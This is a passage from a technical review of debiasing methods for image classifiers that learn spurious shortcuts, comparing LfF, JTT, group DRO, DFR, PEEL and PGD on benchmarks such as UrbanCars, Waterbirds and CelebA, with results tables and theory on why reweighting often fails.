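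The next table gives the accuracies implied by Li and colleagues' results, with the gaps in brackets. As elsewhere, the average weights each group by its share of the training data. Li and colleagues trained JTT's identification model for either one or two epochs.

| Method | Average | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% (15.3) | 86.4% (11.2) | 28.4% (69.2) |
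| LfF | 97.2% | 85.6% (11.6) | 78.8% (18.4) | 34.0% (63.2) |
| JTT, one epoch | 95.9% | 87.8% (8.1) | 82.6% (13.3) | 55.8% (40.1) |
| JTT, two epochs | 94.6% | 71.3% (23.3) | 89.3% (5.3) | 42.5% (52.1) |

LfF and the one-epoch version of JTT narrow the background gap and widen the object gap. The two-epoch version of JTT does the reverse. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole problem, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They also report it on ImageNet, although most of the differences there were very small for LfF and JTT.

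Each of the two middle UrbanCars columns is based on 250 test images, and the results include only one figure per method. The one-epoch version of JTT misclassifies about ten more images with an unusual object than ERM does, a difference that could be due to chance. LfF misclassifies 19 more of these images than ERM, and the two-epoch version of JTT misclassifies about 28 more images with an unusual background.

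### Why the first model picks out one shortcut

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the order in which a network learns the two shortcuts. They compared an ordinary network's predictions on validation images with the labels for the background and the object. After one epoch, the predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. An identification model that stops after one epoch therefore mostly misclassifies images with unusual backgrounds, and JTT gives those images more weight.

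A simplified example shows how this can hurt the other images. Suppose that the identification model uses only the background. It then misclassifies the 400 training images with an unusual background, and the object is still the usual one in 380 of them. If JTT repeats the error set 100 times, the training data change as follows:

| Background | Object | Images | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
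| Usual | Usual | 7,220 | 90.25% | 15% |
| Unusual | Usual | 380 | 4.75% | 80% |
| Usual | Unusual | 380 | 4.75% | 0.8% |
| Unusual | Unusual | 20 | 0.25% | 4% |

The object still matches the class in 95% of the final model's training data, so it is as useful a shortcut as before. Images in which only the object is unusual lose five sixths of their weight, because the identification model classified them correctly.

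The learning order explains the one-epoch result better than the two-epoch result. After two epochs, the network followed both shortcuts about equally, so its mistakes should have reflected both. Yet JTT then narrowed the object gap by almost six points and widened the background gap by eight.

LfF may be even more prone to the problem because its GCE loss reinforces whatever the biased model learns first, which in UrbanCars is the background. JTT users can at least try a different number of epochs, although neither of the two settings tested narrowed both gaps.

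Identifying the unusual images more accurately would not be enough if it covered only one shortcut. When Li and colleagues gave group DRO correct labels for the background alone, the background gap fell to 4.2 points, but the object gap rose to 26.9, compared with 11.3 for ERM. With labels for the object alone, the object gap fell to 0.5 points and the background gap rose to 31.4. With labels for both, the background and object gaps were 10.9 and 3.6 points, both smaller than ERM's. In controlled text tasks, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, likewise found that reweighting examples to counter a known shortcut could make predictions follow a hidden one more closely.

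### A second test and the problem of the baseline

Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars with Li and colleagues' published code and tested JTT on it, but not LfF. JTT's settings were the same as on Spawrious, with the identification model trained for one epoch. The table shows means over three runs, with the gaps in brackets.

| Method | Average | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual | Worst group |
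|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5% | 90.2% (8.3) | 88.4% (10.1) | 37.1% (61.4) | 20.0% |
| JTT | 92.2% | 91.0% (1.2) | 75.8% (16.4) | 75.7% (16.5) | 71.2% |
| Group DRO | 95.0% | 88.2% (6.8) | 90.7% (4.3) | 84.3% (10.7) | 80.5% |
| DFR | 94.2% | 89.4% (4.8) | 90.8% (3.4) | 90.6% (3.6) | 86.9% |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2% and cut the background gap from 8.3 to 1.2 points, but the object gap widened from 10.1 to 16.4 points. The background gap shrank mainly because average accuracy fell by 6.3 points, while accuracy on images with only an unusual background rose by less than a point.

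On images with only an unusual object, accuracy fell by 12.6 points. JTT's object gap varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 4.7 points), so the gap widened by only about 2.3 standard errors, but the widening agrees with Li and colleagues' one-epoch result.

JTT's gain in worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the ERM baseline. On UrbanCars, Joshi and colleagues report 56.8% for ERM and 68.3% for JTT, a lead of 11.5 points. In the other study, JTT's accuracy is nearly the same, but its lead over ERM is 51 points.

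Most of the disagreement probably comes from tuning. Joshi and colleagues used group labels to tune every method, including ERM. Alavi used them to choose JTT's final version but not ERM's, as in the Spawrious experiments. ERM was trained for 100 epochs and had probably fitted nearly every training image by the end. JTT's 51-point lead therefore includes the benefit of choosing a version with group labels, which ERM did not have.

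Li and colleagues' results fall in between in this respect. They used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training each method, and ERM correctly classified 28.4% of the images with two unusual shortcuts. This figure averages over urban and country cars, so accuracy on the worse of the two groups can't be higher than 28.4%.

Joshi and colleagues argue that careful tuning greatly reduces the Whac-A-Mole problem. Their tuning raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 23% over Li and colleagues' results. But their main results don't separate the background gap from the object gap, so a classifier could still have improved on one shortcut at the expense of the other.

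### An additive rule

Alavi also offers a mathematical explanation for the Whac-A-Mole effect. It concerns linear classifiers, which add up the evidence from each feature. The true feature and each shortcut *j* have a strength *s*, and a group's margin is:

$$M=s_{\text{true}}+\sum_{j\ \text{agrees}}s_j-\sum_{j\ \text{disagrees}}s_j$$

A shortcut agrees if it points to the correct class in that group. The classifier gets the group right if *M* is above zero. In one version of the theory, a feature's strength depends on the share *p* of training examples in which it matches the label:

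$$s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A shortcut that matches the label 95% of the time has a strength of 2.94, and one that matches it half the time has a strength of zero. A second version covers training data with no exceptions to the remaining shortcuts. In that version, strength depends on how large a feature's values are, but the additive rule is the same.

In the theory, removing a shortcut means editing every training image so that the shortcut takes a random value. The shortcut then no longer predicts the label, so its term disappears from the sum. The next table shows the effect with made-up strengths of 4 for the car, 3 for the background and 5 for the object.

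| Image | Nothing removed | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both usual | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Only background unusual | 4 − 3 + 5 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Only object unusual | 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both unusual | 4 − 3 − 5 = −4 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

At first, the classifier is right about cars that appear with an unusual object but a typical background, because the car and the background together outweigh the object. Without the background shortcut, the object outweighs the car, and the classifier misclassifies the same images. In general, removing a shortcut that favors the correct class makes the classifier misclassify a group it previously got right if the group's margin was no larger than that shortcut's strength.

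The lowest margin in the table rises from −4 to −1 when the background is removed. Under the rule, removing a shortcut always raises the lowest margin, since that margin belongs to images on which every remaining shortcut disagrees. Removing a shortcut therefore can't reduce worst-group accuracy, though it can harm other groups. The last column shows that removing every shortcut isn't always necessary, because the car outweighs the background in every group once the object is gone.

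The theorem applies to linear classifiers trained on edited images. LfF and JTT usually train deep networks and reweight images without editing them, so applying the rule to them is an inference. It seems reasonable because extra weight on images with unusual backgrounds also weakens the link between background and class. But too much weight reverses the link. In the earlier example with 100 repetitions, the background matched the class in only 16% of the final training data, so the background would count as evidence for the opposite class.

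JTT's results in Alavi's test are close to what the rule predicts for a classifier that has stopped using the background. When the object was unusual, JTT's accuracy was almost the same with a usual background (75.8%) as with an unusual one (75.7%). For ERM, the difference was 51 points.

Under the additive rule, the object gap can also widen without any change in the object's strength, because the group can fail simply by losing the background's support. Li and colleagues instead interpret the wider gap as greater reliance on the object. Alavi found that swapping the object in a test image changed the prediction for 18.0% of images with ERM and 13.7% with JTT. By this measure, JTT's classifier was less sensitive to the object than ERM's, despite its wider object gap.

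### Tests on photographs and on four shortcuts

Alavi tested the rule on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. The background matched the bird's class in 95% of training images and the watermark in 90%. Randomising only the background lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was unusual from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising only the watermark lowered accuracy on images where only the background was unusual from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose in each case, and reached 98.2% when Alavi randomised both shortcuts.

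JTT showed the same trade-off more clearly on this dataset than on UrbanCars. Over three runs, it raised accuracy on images with only an unusual background from 91.7% to 96.7%, but accuracy on images with only an unusual watermark fell from 97.3% to 86.6%. Accuracy on images with both rose from 65.9% to 82.2%.

A harder test used small photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 with four added shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with every combination of shortcuts randomised. When a group still needed one shortcut to counter another, randomising the first lowered the group's accuracy by an average of 32.7 points. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction.

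Removing more shortcuts lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups whose misleading shortcuts had already been randomised, contrary to the prediction that it would do no harm. The network often couldn't tell cats from dogs, and the remaining shortcuts had been leading it to the right answer. Even with all four shortcuts randomised, worst-group accuracy was only 70.9%.

ERM scored 99.2% on images like those in training and 0.0% on the worst group. JTT reached 0.2%, group DRO 34.4% and DFR 43.6%. Alavi attributes these low scores to the worst groups being almost empty in training. If the four shortcuts are independent of each other, the numbers are easy to estimate for 8,000 training images:

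| Shortcuts that mislead | Expected training images |
|---|---|
| None | 6,516 |
| One | 1,372 |
| Two | 108 |
| Three | 4 |
| Four | 0.05 |

All four shortcuts probably never mislead in the same image, so JTT has no such image to up-weight. It could still up-weight images in which one or two mislead, but that evidently didn't help, since its accuracy on images like those in training was still 98.6%. When Alavi swapped the animal but left the shortcuts in place, JTT's classifier gave the new animal's label in only 0.2% of cases.

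Group DRO did much better with the same training images, so the lack of examples isn't the whole explanation. Group DRO had labels for the shortcuts, whereas JTT depended on the mistakes of a first model that could rely on any of four easy rules.

These results need independent replication. The paper is a preprint with a single author, who discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments. An AI-based review checked the proofs. In simulations of the linear case, the rule differed from the fitted classifier on only 0.39% of 7,680 group results.

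### Editing images instead of reweighting them

An edited image can show a combination of features that the training data lack. Alavi's method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), works in four steps:

1. Propose possible edits, such as a new background or a removed watermark.
2. Apply each edit to held-out images, and reject results that appear to have changed the object itself.
3. Measure how much the edit changes the classifier's scores, compared with harmless edits such as flipping the image.
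4. Check a sample of the edits that matter, then retrain the classifier with those features randomised in every training image.

The process repeats until no new edit has a clear effect. In one version of PEEL, the proposals come from the classifier's mistakes, as in LfF and JTT. A vision-language model describes images that the classifier gets wrong or only barely right, and images that it classifies very confidently. Differences between the two sets of descriptions suggest what the shortcut might be. The method therefore only has to use the mistakes to identify what kind of feature is misleading, and doesn't have to find every neglected image.

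Results depend strongly on the quality of the edits. Edits can be exact when images are assembled from separate pieces, as in UrbanCars, because a program can replace the background without changing the car. Alavi edited other images with image generators. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the version that starts from mistakes.

| Method | UrbanCars | Waterbirds | Waterbirds with watermark | CelebA |
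|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.0% | 74.1% | 66.5% | 44.8% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% | 49.8% |
| DFR | 86.9% | 92.2% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.1% | 93.5% | 98.0% | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 72.0% | 80.0% | 78.9% | 42.8% |

With exact edits, PEEL beats DFR on all three datasets where such edits are possible, and all three of its UrbanCars gaps are within two points of zero. But this comparison favours PEEL, because the exact edits come from a short list that already contains each benchmark's real shortcuts. PEEL only has to choose from that list, which someone with a new dataset wouldn't have.

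With generated edits, PEEL does no better than JTT on Waterbirds, and its lead on UrbanCars is well within the variation between runs. The generators rarely damaged the object, but they often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background, and none of the generators could reliably add or remove a watermark.

CelebA is harder still, because gender isn't a separate part of the picture that a program can replace. An automatic check rejected the edits that changed a person's gender directly, since many also changed the hair colour or made the person look like someone else. In two of three runs, no edit passed, and the method returned the ordinary classifier. The third run kept edits involving beards and sports stadiums, and its worst-group accuracy was 35.0%.

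Unlike reweighting, editing can also create wrong labels, by replacing the object in an image but keeping the old label. On Waterbirds with watermarks, Alavi randomised only the background and deliberately put the wrong bird in 5% of the edited images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below that of ordinary training.

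## Would up-weighting work if the right examples were known?

Up-weighting can fail even if every weight goes to the right example. A large network that trains until it fits every image can end up with nearly the same classifier whatever the weights are. Up-weighting also helps little if the network hasn't learned the feature that defines the class, although ordinary networks often encode that feature better than one would expect from their mistakes.

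### Why weights can lose their effect

A small example shows the problem. Suppose a classifier has two inputs: *x₁* measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird, and *x₂* how much the background looks like water. The training data are a waterbird on water at (1, 3), a landbird on land at (−1, −3), a waterbird on land at (4, −1) and a landbird on water at (−4, 1). A linear classifier answers "waterbird" if *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* is positive, and training minimises the weighted logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes:

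$$\text{loss}=\sum_i q_i\ln\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right),\qquad m_i=y_i\,(w_1x_{i1}+w_2x_{i2})$$

Here *q_i* is the weight of image *i*, and *y_i* is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The margin *m_i* is positive if the classifier is right.

Many choices of *w₁* and *w₂* classify all four images correctly. Multiplying both by a larger number then always lowers the loss, so the parameters keep growing and training never reaches a minimum. Once a margin is large, the loss on that image is close to:

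$$q_i\,e^{-m_i}=e^{-(m_i-\ln q_i)}$$

A weight of 100 therefore acts like subtracting ln 100, or about 4.6, from the image's margin. This subtraction matters a lot when margins are around 5 and hardly at all when they are around 500. As the margins keep growing, the classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is the line farthest from its nearest training points. At that boundary in this example, *w₂* is three quarters of *w₁*, and all four points are 2.6 units from the line.

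The table shows the ratio *w₂*/*w₁* that minimises the loss when the parameters have a given length, √(*w₁*² + *w₂*²). A higher ratio means more reliance on the background. The last column is for a new waterbird on land at (3, −5), which the classifier gets right only if the ratio is below 0.6.

| Length of the parameters | Ratio with equal weights | Ratio with 100 times the weight on bias-conflicting images | New image, with the extra weight |
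|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | −0.10 | Right |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.21 | Right |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.49 | Right |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.67 | Wrong |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.73 | Wrong |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0.75 | Wrong |

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) note in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that gradient descent on this loss converges to the maximum-margin boundary with or without weights, as long as a linear classifier can separate the training data. But convergence can be very slow, because the length of the parameter vector grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Plain gradient descent would take an astronomical number of steps to reach the lower rows of the table. Experiments are needed to tell whether real networks get close enough to the limit for this to matter.

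### Experiments with known classes and groups

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relation to the weights. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks with the same weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the noise.)

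The effect of the weights faded long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. A language model that is usually trained for three or four epochs needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes and did not study shortcuts, so their experiments support the general mechanism but don't measure worst-group accuracy.

To test the case that matters for JTT, Sagawa and colleagues used the true group labels and weighted each group by the inverse of its size, so that all groups counted equally. On CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet-10. The narrowest network got 12.4% of its worst training group wrong but reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy on test images. Wide networks fitted all the training images, but their worst-group accuracy fell below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher. On Waterbirds, the best small model reached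 73.4%, while models that fitted everything reached at most 57.6%. The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers on random combinations of fixed image features, so only the CelebA result comes from training a whole network.

These failures can't come from a poor error set, because every weight was based on a correct group label. The small models did better because they couldn't fit every image, so the weights still affected which ones they got wrong.

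### Changing the weights during training

LfF and group DRO keep changing their weights, so a result about fixed weights doesn't automatically cover them. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change but eventually settle at positive values. Its simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and linearly independent inputs, where no training input is a weighted sum of the others. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, and of the parameter values training can reach this way, only one set fits every label. If the training loss goes to zero, training converges to that set regardless of the weights.

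Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks trained with squared loss. For logistic loss, they prove it for linear models, and for wide networks only with a penalty on how far the parameters move from their starting values. Adding a weak penalty to squared-loss training doesn't solve the problem. If the loss still falls below a small value ε, the network's outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to √ε.

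A linear model trained on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, illustrates the theory. Ordinary training, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters, both without a penalty and with a weak one. They did not when the penalty was 100 times stronger than the weak one.

The final model in JTT fits this framework, because its weights are fixed at 1 and λ. It is less clear whether LfF fits, because its weights need not settle as the theorem requires. The weight *W* on an image approaches 1 if the debiased model's loss on that image approaches zero and the biased model's loss doesn't. LfF would end up as ordinary training if this happened for every image, but the biased model's loss also approaches zero on many bias-aligned images.

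The theory also depends on very long training and on networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently.

### Memorising a handful of images

A network can fit a rare group without learning anything that helps with new images from that group. In JTT's Waterbirds experiment, the roughly 49 waterbirds on land in the error set appear about 4,900 times per epoch in total, which is more than the number of images in the original training set. Random cropping and flipping add some variety, but the images still show the same birds. If the network recognises each photograph by an incidental detail, such as the shape of a branch, its training loss can be as low as if it had learned what waterbirds look like.

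Sagawa and colleagues explain why a large network might prefer to memorise the rare images. Among all the linear classifiers that fit the training data, the maximum-margin one needs the smallest parameters, and memorising an image makes the parameters larger. A classifier that relies on the shortcut has to memorise the bias-conflicting images. A classifier that relies on the real feature has to memorise every image in which that feature is unclear. Their bounds on the squared length of the parameters, with positive constants *a*, *b* and *c*, have this form:

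$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2\le a+b\,n_{\text{conflicting}}\qquad\qquad \|w_{\text{real}}\|^2\ge c\,n$$

The first bound grows with the number of bias-conflicting images, and the second with the size of the whole training set. On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has to memorise 240 images. By this rough count, a model that relies on the bird would have to memorise fewer only if the bird's appearance were misleading in fewer than 5% of the training images.

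The proof covers a linear model with a very reliable shortcut, where at most one example in 2,001 is bias-conflicting. In that setting, a large enough model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, which is worse than guessing. In simulations with 10% bias-conflicting examples, worst-group error was about 55% for large models and 28.5% for the best small one. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups or removed the shortcut's signal, large models did better than small ones.

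Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, found signs of memorisation in a network trained on Waterbirds. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, the rare groups looked better separated from the common ones for new images than for training images. This is only a visual impression, but it suggests that the features of memorised images are a poor guide to those of new ones.

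### How to restore the effect

Early stopping and a strong penalty on large parameters help here for the same reason as in group DRO. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty and batch normalisation each restored some of the effect of weighting the examples, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

With early stopping or a penalty, however, the effect of a weight depends on when training stops or how strong the penalty is. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose these settings in a principled way. JTT relies on group-labelled validation images to choose them. Zhai and colleagues add that in large comparisons on real applications, reweighting methods mostly failed to beat ordinary training, even with early stopping.

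Limiting how closely a model's output follows a shortcut can also increase its error on data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves this trade-off for regularised linear regression.

Discarding training images, unlike repeating them, can move the maximum-margin boundary. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on these images reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, about ten points above the best small network trained on all the images with reweighting. The two networks had almost the same average accuracy. However, Idrissi and colleagues found little difference between discarding and reweighting on CelebA after careful tuning, as one would expect if tuning stops training early enough.

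Another option, described by Zhai and colleagues, is a loss that falls like 1/*m^α* for large margins *m* instead of *e^−m*. A weight *q* then acts like dividing the margin by *q*^(1/*α*), and this factor doesn't become negligible as margins grow. For linear classifiers, the weights therefore affect the final boundary.

### What ordinary networks already encode

A classifier can rely on the background even when the network has learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds without any bias-conflicting images. Its accuracy on the worst test group was only 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy on the harder of the two bird types was 94%, almost the same as for a network trained on balanced data. The network's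 score for an image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much like Alavi's additive rule.

Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), uses this by discarding the last layer of a network trained in the ordinary way and training a new one on a small dataset with the same number of images from each group. When that dataset was drawn from the validation set, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as group DRO.

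DFR also shows what happens once the right examples are known. Kirichenko and colleagues compared different ways of retraining the last layer with true group labels:

| Images for the last layer | How the groups are balanced | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Drawing rare groups more often | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| Training images | Discarding images from larger groups (DFR) | 90.2% | 80.7% |
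| New images | Drawing rare groups more often | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| New images | Discarding images from larger groups (DFR) | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Drawing rare groups more often is a form of up-weighting, and it performs worst on images the network has already been trained on. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because DFR also uses a penalty that removes irrelevant features and averages several retrained layers.

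Memorisation seems to explain part of the advantage of new images. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed images of blond men from the data used to learn the features, then used those images to retrain the last layer, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 80.7% to 89.0%. The same change made almost no difference on Waterbirds.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to test whether group DRO learns better features than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, group DRO initially scored 90.6% and ordinary training 68.8%. After both networks got a new last layer, group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%. Across six image and text datasets, group DRO and simple reweighting gained at most one or two points over ordinary training once DFR had replaced the last layer. Most of their benefit therefore came from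 how the last layer combines the features.

Izmailov and colleagues did not test LfF or JTT, but the same is plausible for them, since both also reweight training images. If so, tests that retrain only the last layer, such as Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, are fairer to LfF and JTT than they appear.

### How much comes from pretraining

Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effect of ImageNet pretraining from the effect of training on the dataset itself. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50.

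| How the network learned its features | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, pretraining accounts for most of the result. A pretrained network that has never trained on the dataset's training images gets 88.7% with a new last layer, while one without pretraining gets 53.9%, little better than guessing between two classes. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the training set being too small for learning good features from scratch. On CelebA, which is far larger, pretraining adds only about three points.

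Further training on Waterbirds adds little when a network has been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues got 94.0% with the pretrained features and 94.3% after further training. That version of ImageNet includes many of the same kinds of bird, so they advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

They also found that networks with higher average accuracy usually had higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. A new last layer may therefore have less to recover on harder tasks. One of their datasets, FMOW, has satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, with the region of the world as the shortcut. Their best accuracy in the worst region was 50.6%, compared with the previous best of 47.6%, but about half of the images in that region were still misclassified.

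### When the feature is missing

A network may never learn the true feature if the shortcut is very simple and has no exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks, without pretraining, to tell cars from trucks in images that had the vehicle in the bottom half and a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. When the digit always matched the vehicle, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Fitting a new last layer to this network worked about as well as fitting one to a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4%, so the first network had apparently learned nothing specific to cars and trucks.

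When the digit was misleading in 1% of the training images, a new last layer recovered nearly all of the accuracy of training without the digit. A few exceptions can therefore be enough for a network to learn the feature, even if its original last layer makes little use of it. But this result comes from small images with two classes, so a harder task may need more exceptions.

The feature can also be present but too weak. On coloured digits in five classes, DFR scored 77.3% when colour always matched the class, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on data without that link. DFR also did poorly in Alavi's test with four shortcuts. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that DFR can improve worst-group accuracy on medical data but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

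ImageNet networks show a similar limit when texture is the shortcut. On images whose shape suggests one class and texture another, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining only the last layer on Stylized ImageNet raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. However, training the whole network gave lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 60.3% compared with 65.1% for retraining the last layer.

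## Which later changes to these methods help on harder images?

Later methods change how the first model finds neglected images, how the final classifier uses them, or both. Several beat LfF and JTT on datasets with two to ten classes, but there is little evidence that they help on datasets with more classes.

### A more biased first model

LfF fails when its biased model learns the target along with the shortcut, as happened in Lee and colleagues' tests on faces. BiasEnsemble addresses this by removing bias-conflicting images from the biased model's training data. It first trains several models briefly with generalised cross-entropy (GCE), each from a different random start, and keeps an image only if most of them classify it correctly with high confidence. The biased model trains on the remaining images, while the debiased model still trains on all of them. The filter doesn't use group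 labels, but users must choose the number of models, their training time and the confidence threshold.

The filter can keep the biased model from learning the target, but it doesn't separate hard images from bias-conflicting ones. On a hard task, it would also remove many ordinary images that are difficult for the models. The biased model would then have a high loss on those images, and LfF would give them extra weight.

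The biased committee replaces the single first model with many small classifiers, each trained on a different random subset of the data. The fewer of them classify an image correctly, the more weight the image gets when the main classifier trains. Most of the small classifiers rely on the shortcut because a random subset contains few exceptions to it. Using many classifiers evens out their individual chance mistakes, but not the mistakes that nearly all of them make on hard images.

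Arda Fazla and Abolfazl Hashemi strengthen the bias in another way in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. After each epoch, their first model gives every image a new weight based on its loss *ℓ_i*:

$$\text{weight}_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

An image with almost no loss gets a weight near 1, one with the median loss gets 0.37, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05. Like GCE, the rule reinforces whatever the model learned first. But it compares each image's loss with the median instead of using the probability directly, so the weight at the median loss is the same however many classes there are. This might avoid GCE's weak early updates on data with many classes, but Fazla and Hashemi only tested datasets with at most ten classes.

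They checked the rule on Waterbirds, where the bird and the background can be separated. If the first model has learned only the background, its losses should resemble those of a model trained on backgrounds alone. The table gives the cosine similarity between the first model's losses and those of two other models, one trained on backgrounds alone and one on birds alone. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

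| First model | Similarity to background-only model | Similarity to bird-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Fazla and Hashemi's rule | 0.823 | 0.568 |
| GCE, *q* = 0.7 | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| GCE, *q* = 0.9 | 0.756 | 0.641 |

Their model picks up more of the background and less of the bird, though the difference is moderate. Raising *q* didn't help GCE.

### A finer signal than right or wrong

JTT reduces the first model's output to a single fact about each image, whether the model got it right. Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*, use the size of the gradient instead, which is how strongly the image would change the model. Their method, per-sample gradient-based debiasing (PGD), has three steps:

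1. Train a biased model with GCE.
2. For each image, calculate the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy for the last layer's parameters, and make the image's sampling probability proportional to the gradient's length.
3. Continue training from the biased model's parameters, drawing images with these probabilities and varying them with random rotations and colour changes.

For the last layer's weights *V*, the length has a simple form:

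$$\left\|\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial V}\right\|=\|p-y\|\cdot\|z\|$$

Here *p* is the list of predicted probabilities, *y* has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, and *z* is the image's features. With two classes and features of equal length, the sampling probability is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the correct class. An image whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.05 is then 95 times as likely to be sampled as one at 0.99, while images at 0.45 and 0.55 are 55 and 45 times as likely as the one at 0.99. PGD therefore avoids JTT's jump in sampling probability at the decision threshold.

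With more classes, an image's weight also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong classes. In a ten-class task where the correct class gets 0.05, the image has about a third more weight if one wrong class gets the other 0.95 than if the nine wrong classes share it equally. This slightly favours confident mistakes, which a shortcut tends to cause, over uncertain ones. A wrong label can also cause a confident mistake, but Ahn and colleagues explicitly assume that the data contain no wrong labels.

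Their hardest artificial test is Multi-bias MNIST. The task is to name a digit in an image that also contains a letter, an item of clothing and a Japanese character, each with its own colour. Seven attributes besides the digit's shape act as shortcuts because they usually match the digit. Each independently fails to match in 10%, 20% or 30% of the images. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test data, averaged over three runs.

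| Dataset | Bias-conflicting images (per shortcut) | ERM | LfF | JTT | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-bias MNIST | 10% | 25.2% | 19.2% | 25.3% | 61.4% |
| Multi-bias MNIST | 20% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 68.0% | 89.1% |
| Multi-bias MNIST | 30% | 87.6% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.9% | 33.3% | 33.6% | 42.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.3% | 50.2% | 45.1% | 52.4% |
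| BAR | Not stated | 63.2% | 64.4% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 77.8% | 82.1% | 77.9% | 84.2% |

With seven strong shortcuts, PGD beats LfF and JTT by at least 36 points. On the photographs of actions in BAR, it beats ordinary training (ERM) by only about two points. The random colour changes may also contribute to the gain on digits, because they weaken any shortcut that depends on colour.

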